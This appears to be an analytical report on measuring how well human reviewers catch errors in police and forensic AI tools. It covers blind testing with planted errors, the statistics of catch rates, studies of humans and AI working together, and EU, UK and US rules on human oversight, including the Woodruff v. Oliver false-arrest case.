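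The agency can tell B from C by having someone check the overrides against the source. That person would find 15 of B's 25 overrides justified, compared with about one in 50 of C's. Checking approvals is much less productive, because B's 975 approvals include only 5 errors, and a random sample of 100 would contain none of them 58 per cent of the time.

Review times can show that a check was rushed, but not that it was careful. They become more useful once the agency knows which errors reviewers missed. If the misses came mostly in hurried reviews, more time may help, but it probably won't if reviewers spent as long on the errors they missed as on those they caught.

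### Building a realistic error

The most realistic seeded errors copy the tool's own mistakes, which an agency can collect from validation tests and from justified overrides. For a face search, a quality team could film a volunteer and run a still from the footage against a test database that doesn't include them. Every face on the list will be wrong, but the software will have chosen each one as it would in a real case. The people in the test database should be volunteers too, so that no stranger enters a police file as a suspect.

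To test reviewers of interview summaries, the team could record an actor playing a witness, have the tool summarise the recording, and then add a bag that nobody mentioned or remove the witness's mention of contact lenses. To test reviewers of a classifier's output, it could load a test phone with photographs of weapons that the software is known to overlook. Errors as obvious as Draft One's squirrel spies would be too easy to catch.

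The mix of planted errors matters as much as their realism. Suppose reviewers catch 14 of 15 invented facts (93 per cent) and 6 of 15 omissions (40 per cent) planted in summaries, for an overall rate of 67 per cent. If four-fifths of the tool's real errors are omissions and the rest are invented facts, reviewers are catching only about half of the tool's real errors. An agency should therefore report the catch rate for each kind of error separately, and weight any overall figure by how often each kind occurs in real work.

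### Keeping reviewers unaware

Reviewers shouldn't be able to tell which items are tests, because people work differently when they know. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* describes a US Centers for Disease Control study of clinical laboratories. Most of the laboratories had perfect scores on tests they knew about. When the researchers disguised the samples as ordinary work, the same laboratories scored at least 27 percentage points lower. On the tests they knew about, they had used their most experienced staff, repeated the analysis, or sent the sample to another laboratory.

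The federal body OSAC recommends telling staff that tests take place, but not which items are tests. This also seems fairer than keeping the testing secret.

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which works mainly for the city's police, has run blind tests since 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the center's quality division creates a test case. Staff take a genuine case number from the police system, invent a suspect with an online name generator, choose a Houston address from a map, and submit the item through the police property room. The request names a real officer who has agreed to this. The division tells the officer about each test in case an analyst calls with a question.

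Examiners recognized 51 of the 901 hidden tests they completed by the end of 2018. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff began writing with their nondominant hand. A crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would hold it. One examiner guessed correctly because a gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it. In a smaller trial by the Dutch police, firearms examiners recognized 3 of 21 tests hidden among 779 real cases.

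Test AI outputs should be easier to disguise as real casework than physical test evidence, since there is no packaging or handwriting to get wrong. But a reviewer may notice that a case has no earlier paperwork, or that the detective never asks for the result. Houston's forensic lab uses case managers to handle communication between analysts and investigators, which makes these signs less noticeable and keeps biasing information away from the analysts.

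### Getting the error out again

If a planted false match reached a real investigation, somebody could be arrested. It is safest to plant one in a wholly fictitious case, where nobody would act on it. Houston also limits where its test material can go. Its fingerprint tests involve only burglaries and other non-violent crimes, because examiners search prints from those crimes only in the local database, which holds five sets of volunteers' prints under false names. An internal list of profiles keeps the DNA tests out of the national database.

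Under Houston Forensic Science Center's *HFSC Quality Manual* (2025), staff track each test item like real evidence until the case is complete. The quality division may then dispose of the item or reuse it. An agency testing AI review could similarly keep a register of outputs with planted errors, hide it from reviewers, and set its software to block those outputs from leaving the review queue. It should also check regularly that it has withdrawn every planted error.

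*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) describes a problem with marking test bullets. The centre labelled bullets with ink visible only under ultraviolet light so that staff could later tell which gun had fired each one. Some bullets went out unmarked or lost their ink during examination, and the centre had to drop 12 comparisons because it no longer knew the right answer.

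### What 20 out of 30 can show

A catch rate from 30 planted errors is a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 20, the rate is 67 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 47 to 83 per cent. If they catch all 30, the true miss rate could still be near 10 per cent, calculated with the same formula used for a clean sample of discarded files. An agency needs about 85 planted errors to estimate a catch rate of about two-thirds to within 10 percentage points.

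Houston aimed to make tests 5 per cent of each section's casework. At that rate, a unit that reviews 30 face searches a week would plant three tests every two weeks and take 20 weeks to reach 30 tests. Smaller sections would take longer. Slides in Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026) show that its multimedia section, which handles phones, computers and video, got about one test a month in 2025. Even if the section passed all 12 in a year, its true failure rate could be as high as 22 per cent.

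The agency also needs the false rejection rate, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. It can estimate the rate by checking overrides or by planting correct outputs among the wrong ones.

### Results from Houston

Hundl and colleagues report that analysts completed all 901 tests satisfactorily, but the meaning of that result depends on what the laboratory counted as satisfactory. In fingerprint work, an examiner who found no match passed if the search software had left the right person off the candidate list. The examiner had made no error, but the laboratory had still failed to identify the person.

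*Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2025), from CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics, reports on 376 prints that a quality division planted in 144 test cases. Examiners never matched a print to the wrong person, and they missed the right person only twice when the software had listed them. But they reported no match for 41 per cent of the prints, although the source was in the database. The software placed the right person in its top ten only 41.7 per cent of the time.

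This is the best evidence here that human review of a search tool can work. More than half the searches left the right person out of the top ten, so examiners had many chances to accept a lookalike, but they never did. The results also show that even excellent reviewers can do little about people the tool leaves out. Poor prints explain some of the misses, but examiners also reported no match for 28 per cent of the prints in the best quality group.

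Neuman and colleagues analysed 558 conclusions from firearms tests and found no false identifications or false eliminations, but examiners answered "inconclusive" in 225 cases that had a definite answer. These were 31 per cent of the pairs fired from the same gun and 74 per cent of the pairs fired from different guns. The laboratory had made many of the tests hard on purpose, and it accepts "inconclusive" when the marks don't support a firmer conclusion. The section's own managers judged when that was the case, so the error-free result is less independent than it looks.

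An agency testing AI review has to decide in advance how to count "cannot tell" answers. If a reviewer gives that answer to a planted false match, the match goes no further, so it is reasonable to count it as caught. The agency must then count "cannot tell" on a correct output as a false rejection. Otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by answering "cannot tell" every time.

### Results from airport screening

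Airports plant errors on a much larger scale. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener presses the button to report a threat, the system shows whether it was a projection. If it was, the projected image disappears at once and the screener checks the real bag again without it.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who found more projected threats also found more of the real items that testers hid in their bags. But they found only 79 per cent of the real items, a lower rate than for projections, perhaps partly because projections can look artificial. In Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection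 for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, screeners saw artefacts in 24 per cent of a sample of projections. Planted errors are therefore better for comparing reviewers or years than for estimating the share of real errors an agency catches.

The airport study also shows why individuals shouldn't be judged too soon. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 projections per screener before 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people rather than chance. They recommend reaching at least 80 per cent before a score has consequences, which took between 159 and 324 projections depending on the period. As average scores rose towards 90 per cent, the test became worse at telling screeners apart. The screeners may have improved or come to recognise the images, but the data don't show which. The airport also had no usable figures on false alarms.

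Most forensic units will never plant 100 errors per reviewer. They can instead measure how often the unit as a whole catches planted errors, and use each reviewer's misses for training.

### The person, the tool and both together

To show that reviewers and the tool do better together than either does alone, an agency needs more than a good catch rate. It has to compare three arms on items with known answers: reviewers working without the tool, the tool's unreviewed output, and reviewers working with the tool. No reviewer should see the same item twice, so half the reviewers can do one set of items with the tool and a second set without it, while the other half do the reverse.

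Vendors' studies often don't test the tool on its own, so they can miss cases where it does better without a reviewer. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, as a forensic reviewer does. The paper reports differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two groups' average results in standard deviations. People did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.64), but people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

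When people were better than the AI, combining the two gave better results than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made results worse than the AI's alone (*g* = −0.54). Two tasks from one of the experiments show this pattern, as does the first of Carragher and Hancock's face matching experiments.

| Task | Person alone | Tool alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81 per cent | 73 per cent | 90 per cent |
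| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 per cent | 73 per cent | 69 per cent |
| Matching faces | 75.5 per cent | 97.6 per cent | 83.5 per cent |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the tool. According to Mueller and colleagues, a person and a tool do better together than either would alone only if the person corrects the tool's errors and defers to the tool when they would otherwise make an error themselves. In face matching, Carragher and colleagues found that only a relatively skilled subgroup managed this.

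Those 2024 findings mostly concern older kinds of AI. The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the figures. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) drew on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People again did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53), but the combination again did worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone, and the researchers' checks on the agents were small. Still, it is hard to dismiss the agreement between two analyses that share almost no papers.

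None of this is forensic casework, and some forensic tasks can't include an arm in which a person works alone. No examiner can search a large fingerprint database by eye, so Houston could not have compared its results with those of a person working alone. It could make that comparison at the next step, where an examiner decides whether two prints match. In face searching, an agency could run all three arms on pairs of photographs.

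### When the reviewer makes results worse

Leaving aside how serious each mistake is, a reviewer improves accuracy only if:

share of outputs that are wrong × catch rate > share that are correct × false rejection rate

Reviewer B passes this test, catching 15 errors and rejecting 10 correct outputs. If the tool improves until only 5 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, and B's two rates stay the same, B will catch about 4 of the 5 errors and still reject about 10 correct outputs. The tool with B would then make about 11 mistakes, compared with 5 for the tool alone, because there are fewer errors for B to catch.

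The two kinds of mistake rarely do equal harm, so B is still worth keeping if letting a wrong output through does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. That is very probably true of a face match that could lead to an arrest, since detectives can pursue a rejected lead in other ways. It may not be true of software that only suggests which files to read first, in which case the agency could drop the review.

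An agency may also have good reason to keep a reviewer for work the tool can't do, such as finding out where the suspect was on the day. It could then leave the comparison to the tool and give the enquiries to the reviewer. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better joint results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although they caution that the studies may have differed in other ways. The reassurance that a human signature gives to everyone else can't justify keeping a reviewer who catches almost no errors.

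### After a poor result

The agency's most urgent job is to find the errors that reviewers have already missed. If it used 10,000 outputs last year, 2 per cent of them were wrong and reviewers caught two-thirds of those, they missed about 67 errors. With a test of only 30, the true number could be anywhere from about 35 to 105. Staff should first recheck the outputs that contributed to arrests, charges or decisions to clear someone, and tell prosecutors why.

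The quality team can then find out why reviewers missed errors by giving them new errors of the same kind, with the source material open and no time limit. If the reviewers catch these, they need more time or better access to the source material in their normal work. If they still miss them, they need training or replacing, or the check may be one that people can't do.

Reviewers should also learn what they missed. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and finds tentative evidence that people and AI performed better together when participants learnt whether they had been right. Explanations from the AI were associated with better results when participants also had this feedback and worse results when they didn't.

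In one Houston test, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box for fingerprint work on a drugs package. The laboratory responded by having evidence technicians look for the tick too. But a technician can also miss it, so software that kept the case from being opened until someone had dealt with the request would be more dependable. After any change, the agency should test again with errors that reviewers haven't seen.

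### Objections to planting errors

Some staff will resent being deceived, and every planted case takes time from a real one. Announcing the programme in advance and not basing disciplinary decisions on small samples partly address the resentment. Houston tries to make the tests something of a game, giving analysts a Starbucks gift card when they correctly spot one and charging them a dollar when they mistake a real case for a test. The cost is mostly labour. Supplies for the digital forensics tests came to $378 in 2018, but Hundl and colleagues estimate that a laboratory-wide programme needs at least two full-time staff.

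The gift card encourages analysts to hunt for tests, and those who suspect one may take unusual care. Hundl and colleagues accept this drawback because each discovery shows them how to improve the disguise. An agency can report the catch rate with and without the errors that reviewers recognised as tests. Managers can also game the test by planting easy errors or marking generously, which is a reason to have people outside the unit build and score it.

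Planting errors also makes errors more common, so reviewers will probably catch a larger share of them. If the programme stops, the catch rate could fall, and the agency shouldn't keep quoting the old figure.

Small agencies could pool their results to get a larger sample, but only if they use the same tool in the same way. Otherwise, the average would mix results from different procedures and would not describe any of them.

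Software updates are the hardest problem. Houston's manual requires staff to check the performance of any method they change, and to revalidate the affected parts if performance has changed. For AI review, this means testing the reviewers as well as the software after an update, using errors from the new version because it may no longer make the old ones. A unit that needs 20 weeks to plant 30 errors can't keep up with software that changes every month. It could postpone updates until it has finished a round of tests, or give reviewers a concentrated open test before each new version goes into use. Reviewers will probably do better on an open test than in casework, so a poor score is a good reason to delay the update, but a good score still needs to be confirmed with hidden errors.

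## What laws and courts require of the reviewer

None of the main laws on AI review in Europe, the UK or the US sets a minimum share of AI errors that reviewers must catch. They regulate review less directly. The EU's AI Act governs the AI system and how an agency sets up its use, UK data protection law governs the decision about a person, and US rules of evidence govern what a jury may hear. A nominal review would satisfy some of these rules and break others, though often nobody would discover the breach.

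### The EU's AI Act

The Act classes many police tools as "high-risk", including remote biometric identification, such as software that compares a face from camera footage with a database. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the rules on human oversight. They apply mainly to the provider, the company that supplies the system, which must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The reviewer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

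A provider could meet all of these requirements with a manual that explains automation bias and a screen that has a reject button, even if the reviewer approves every output. Making reviewers aware of automation bias is probably the weakest of the protections, since Naser and colleagues found that telling people to ignore similarity percentages did not measurably reduce their mistakes.

The power to disregard an output is more useful, but it doesn't protect a reviewer whose manager resents its use. Article 26 of the Act addresses this by requiring the deployer, here the police force, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A force that gave one person 400 outputs to review per shift would find it hard to show that it had met this requirement.

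For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also requires that nobody act on an identification until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The Act doesn't explicitly require the second person to be unaware of the first one's answer. If "separately" means only that each person signs, two nominal reviews would be enough, though a court could read the word more strictly. The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A member state can therefore remove it for the police, who are among the most likely users.

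Another rule, set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*, has no such exception. It bars police from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the output of a search of recorded footage. A force could argue that a decision was not based "solely" on the search because an officer had also glanced at the two photographs. Thames Valley Police defended the arrest of Alvi Choudhury this way.

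Police searching recorded footage for a particular suspect must also get authorisation from a judicial or administrative authority, either in advance or within 48 hours, according to *Deployer obligations* from the Austrian regulator RTR. But the Act exempts the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts linked to the offence, so an ordinary search using a still from a shop camera may need no permission.

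The high-risk list also includes systems that assess the reliability of evidence. The Act excludes some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, so it is less clear whether the list covers the tools whose omissions are hardest to notice, such as a classifier that sorts seized files or a language model that summarises an interview.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review confirms that this includes systems used in law enforcement. Separate transitional rules cover systems already in use. In the recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers attribute the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for checking compliance. They also softened a duty on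 staff training. Employers previously had to ensure that staff had sufficient "AI literacy", and now have to take measures to support its development.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the UK's rules on automated decisions, including a separate set for the police that has applied since February 2026. These rules treat a decision as "based solely on automated processing" if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. They cover decisions that have an adverse legal effect, or a similarly serious adverse effect, on a person, which would very probably include an arrest.

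The Act doesn't spell out what makes involvement meaningful, but the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, described it in earlier guidance on AI. Under that guidance, reviewers should check a recommendation instead of applying it routinely, weigh it against other information, and have the authority and competence to go against it. That is close to active review. If the review were only nominal, the decision would legally be fully automated, even if an officer had signed it.

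The force would have to tell the person about the decision and let them contest it and ask for a human to intervene. If the decision relied on biometric data, the force would also need the person's explicit consent or a law that required or authorised the decision. The force can skip notification, challenge and human intervention where they would prejudice an investigation, provided that it reconsiders the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable. Someone wrongly arrested may therefore already be in custody when the first proper review takes place. Ministers can also make regulations defining which arrangements count as meaningful human involvement, which could make the test stricter or much easier to pass.

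The rules don't cover every AI output. A classifier's selection of 900 files or a draft witness summary can influence the decision to charge, but neither is ordinarily a decision about a person.

Equality law may require more than human review. Singh and Devi cite *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020), in which the Court of Appeal found that a force's use of live facial recognition broke privacy and equality rules. The force pointed out that an officer always checked a match before anyone acted on it. The court held that this did not meet the force's duty to find out whether the software was biased, partly because people also make mistakes when identifying faces. A force in England or Wales therefore can't use human review as a reason not to test the tool for bias.

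### Stopping a use before the checks are ready

An agency can also forbid a use of AI until it has a review that works. In June 2026 Alex Murray, head of PoliceAI, a new national centre for the 43 police forces in England and Wales, disclosed that the centre had asked some forces to stop using AI to draft court statements and similar material. Those forces had begun using commercial tools before anyone had fully assessed the tools, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements*, which draws on the Financial Times. The request was a precaution, since Murray knew of no prosecution that had collapsed because of the tools.

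It was also more a request than a legal ban. The UK government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes most police AI as the work of chief officers, who answer to their elected police and crime commissioners. *Police use of AI* (Cardoso, 2026), written for the campaign group Liberty, argues that forces have been introducing such systems for years without any governance or oversight.

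Two investigations in Derbyshire, both still at the allegation stage, may show what worried the centre. Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026) reports that the local force began a criminal investigation into whether an officer perverted the course of justice by using AI to create evidential material in several cases. The IOPC is separately investigating a senior detective for alleged gross misconduct. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot* (2026) says the detective allegedly used Copilot to formulate policy decisions, assess risk and justify decisions in criminal investigations. The force had approved Copilot for drafting and summarising, on condition that officers entered no operational or personal data.

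A pause doesn't depend on how alert a reviewer is, but it loses the time that the tool would have saved, and it fails if officers ignore it. The pause is also narrow. The College of Policing's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026) announced a PoliceAI centre to help forces adopt Copilot, and the same organisation is developing tools to prepare case files, for a planned national rollout in 2027. How much the pause achieves will depend on whether those tools come with a review that somebody has tested.

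### US rules on evidence and probable cause

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The side offering an expert must show that it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. Judges often assess reliability with factors from the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert*. Singh and Devi list these factors as whether the method is testable, whether others have reviewed and published it, its known or potential error rate, the standards that govern its use, and its acceptance among specialists.

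The last part of Rule 702 is the most relevant to a reviewer. A DNA analyst who accepted the software's ratio without looking at the chart could show that the program was reliable in general, but not that anyone had applied it reliably to this sample. A nominal review should therefore fail if the judge asks about this, but judges don't always ask for much detail. Afroze (2026), in *Governing Algorithmic Evidence*, criticises a 2021 federal appeal decision that admitted results from the DNA program STRmix without requiring separate error rates for simple and complex mixtures.

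A proposed Rule 707 would apply most of Rule 702's test to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. It would stop a prosecutor from avoiding Rule 702 by handing the jury a printout, but it would add nothing when an expert testifies. The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The rule is not in force, and on the usual timetable it could not take effect before December 2027.

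Maryland regulates an earlier stage. Under a statute in force since October 2024, a face match can't be the sole basis for a positive identification or for probable cause, the level of suspicion that police need for an arrest. Police also need independently obtained evidence. An officer's comparison of the same two photographs shouldn't qualify, because the search supplied one of them. Unlike the European and British rules, this one is useful even if the reviewer is bad at comparing faces. It was not yet in force when guards arrested Kimberlee Williams on a Maryland warrant in 2021.

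### Woodruff v. Oliver

Few US courts have had to consider directly whether human review can make up for a bad face search. A federal court in Detroit came close in Porcha Woodruff's lawsuit against the detective who obtained the warrant for her arrest. The facts here come from the court's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2025).

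In January 2023 a man reported a carjacking in which a woman he had spent the day with seemed to have helped the robber. Detective LaShauntia Oliver sent the police intelligence unit video stills of a woman returning the victim's phone to a petrol station. The woman's hat hid her forehead, eyebrows and hairline. Software returned 73 candidates and an investigator narrowed them to one, Woodruff. An analyst reviewed the choice and a manager confirmed it.

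The next day the victim picked an eight-year-old photograph of Woodruff from a line-up. A police captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate then approved the warrant. Police had another lead, because the man they found driving the stolen car had looked at a picture of the woman, called her "Trinidad" and said they were Facebook friends.

Oliver first made a proper check when she saw Woodruff in custody. She knew immediately that Woodruff was the wrong person, because Woodruff was eight months pregnant. By then Oliver lacked the authority to release her, a decision she said was "above" a detective because there was a valid warrant. Oliver told her superiors, tried to reach the prosecutor, and told the magistrate at the first hearing. Woodruff was released that evening, but the charges lasted until 7 March, nearly three weeks after the arrest.

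Judge Judith Levy ruled for Oliver in August 2025 without a trial. A warrant approved by a magistrate is generally a complete defence to a claim of false arrest. To overcome that defence, Woodruff had to show that Oliver had knowingly or recklessly made false statements or omissions, and that they mattered to probable cause. She argued that a fifteen-minute drive to her house would have cleared her. The judge replied that the validity of a warrant depends on the contents of the application, and that Woodruff had cited no law requiring Oliver to investigate further.

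Woodruff's best evidence was that her criminal record, which Oliver had read before applying for the warrant, listed a tattoo on her upper right arm, and Oliver had seen none on the woman in the video. The judge accepted that leaving this out of the application may have been negligent, but not that it was reckless. She also thought the omission wasn't material, because the tattoo could have been small, faded or hidden. A careful reviewer would have treated the mismatch as a reason to find out more, but the law on false arrest requires much less of an officer than good practice does.

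Judge Levy didn't decide whether the face search had spoiled the line-up, so it would be wrong to cite the case as approval of a line-up after such a search. The ACLU, an outside party, had argued in a brief that the search did spoil it, but Woodruff expressly declined to adopt the argument, and a court generally can't rule on a point that neither side has raised. Levy nevertheless called the ACLU's arguments about the technology compelling. She repeated its warning that a false match can distort a line-up, and noted that nothing in the record showed how the investigator got from 73 candidates to one.

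Even with the argument, Woodruff would probably have lost. Officials have qualified immunity from damages claims unless earlier law gave them fair warning that their conduct was unconstitutional, and nobody had found a sufficiently similar case. If a court grants immunity without deciding whether the conduct was unconstitutional, the next officer has no warning either, and the same defense can succeed again.

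### The same arrest under other rules

Imagining the Detroit arrest under each of the other laws is a good way to test them, because so many people had approved the lead.

| Rule | What the police could point to | What Woodruff could answer |
|---|---|---|
| EU: two people verify separately | Three people in the intelligence unit approved the lead | No record shows that any of them worked separately |
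| EU: no adverse decision based solely on the output | The victim's choice from the line-up | The search chose the face he was shown |
| UK: meaningful human involvement | Several people with authority to refuse | Nobody recorded what they compared or why |
| US: Rule 702 | The rule never came into play | The charges ended before any trial |
| Maryland: independently obtained evidence | The line-up | It depended on the search |
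| Detroit's present policy: more than a search and a line-up | Nothing else placed Woodruff at the scene | The police should not have asked for a warrant |

Only the last rule, a police policy that Detroit adopted afterwards, gives a fairly certain answer. It works because it names the two steps that are not enough. The more general the duty, the more easily a force can satisfy it with signatures. Ben Green makes a similar criticism of oversight policies.

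### Why so few reviews reach a judge

The federal rules of evidence, except those on privilege, don't apply when a magistrate issues an arrest warrant. At trial, the prosecution can present the witness's identification and leave out the face recognition search. Afroze describes courts accepting that a face match is only a lead that a detective has "confirmed", so they don't examine the software, even though the detective's judgement followed from its match.

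Most US criminal cases also end in a guilty plea or with the prosecutor dropping the charges, so no jury hears how the police found the defendant. Dropping the charges was right for Woodruff and Williams, but it meant no criminal court examined the reviews.

Some defendants who go to trial never learn that police used AI. Others can't afford an expert or can't get access to the software. Afroze cites cases in which California and Pennsylvania courts refused to make the developers of DNA programs disclose their source code, and a 2021 case in which a New Jersey court ordered disclosure under conditions of secrecy. The code is often less useful for challenging the human review than the candidate list and the reviewer's notes are.

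A defence lawyer must first ask whether anyone used AI at any stage, including before the arrest. In Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026), computing lecturer Simon Thorne suggests also asking what information went into the system, what came out, whether anyone checked every claim against the original evidence, what they changed, and whether a complete record exists. For a face search, the lawyer should also ask who chose the candidate, whether that person had seen the scores, and what evidence came from outside the search.

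The lawyer then needs to connect the answers to a legal test. To attack a US warrant, the lawyer needs messages, logs or earlier reports that show what the officer knew when signing the application, and why the missing fact would have mattered to the magistrate. Showing that the review was poor isn't enough. At trial, the reviewer's notes could support an objection under Rule 702 or a cross-examination about what the reviewer did. Woodruff's case shows that the lawyer has to make the argument about the face search, because the judge can't make it for them.

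### Regulation or courtroom scrutiny

Afroze argues that the EU's approach is more coherent than the US one. EU regulators can demand documents and logs before a tool harms anybody. The duties apply whether or not a defendant has a good lawyer, and they cover searches that produce only a lead. A US court hears one case at a time, usually long after the arrest, and a judge with little technical training has to rely on what the two sides provide.

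A regulator can find a complete set of documents and still not know whether anyone is checking the outputs. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests cannot easily handle a requirement that oversight be effective. An inspector can confirm that a reject button works and that staff attended a course on automation bias, but would need an experiment to find out whether staff resist that bias. The European rules also have no track record yet, because the duties for high-risk systems won't apply for another year.

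A good cross-examination can get closer to what happened during a review. A lawyer can ask the examiner which features differed, how long the comparison took and what was on the screen, and the examiner has to answer on oath. This can work very well for exposing a single review that was done in name only, but it can't show how often the same unit makes the same mistake, and it happens only if the case reaches a hearing.

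European regulation therefore seems better suited to reaching the many ordinary reviews, if regulators enforce it, while a court is better at examining a particular review. The two could support each other. Afroze proposes that courts presume AI evidence inadmissible if the required technical documents are missing, and refuse to treat an output as the basis of a conclusion if human oversight was deficient. US courts have no duty to follow these proposals.

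Judges could do something similar under existing law. One of the *Daubert* factors is the "known or potential error rate", and when a person has reviewed the output, the relevant rate is that of the person and the tool together. A defence lawyer can already ask for that combined rate. If the laboratory has measured only the software's error rate, the judge can consider that when deciding whether the reviewer's opinion is reliable enough for a jury to hear.
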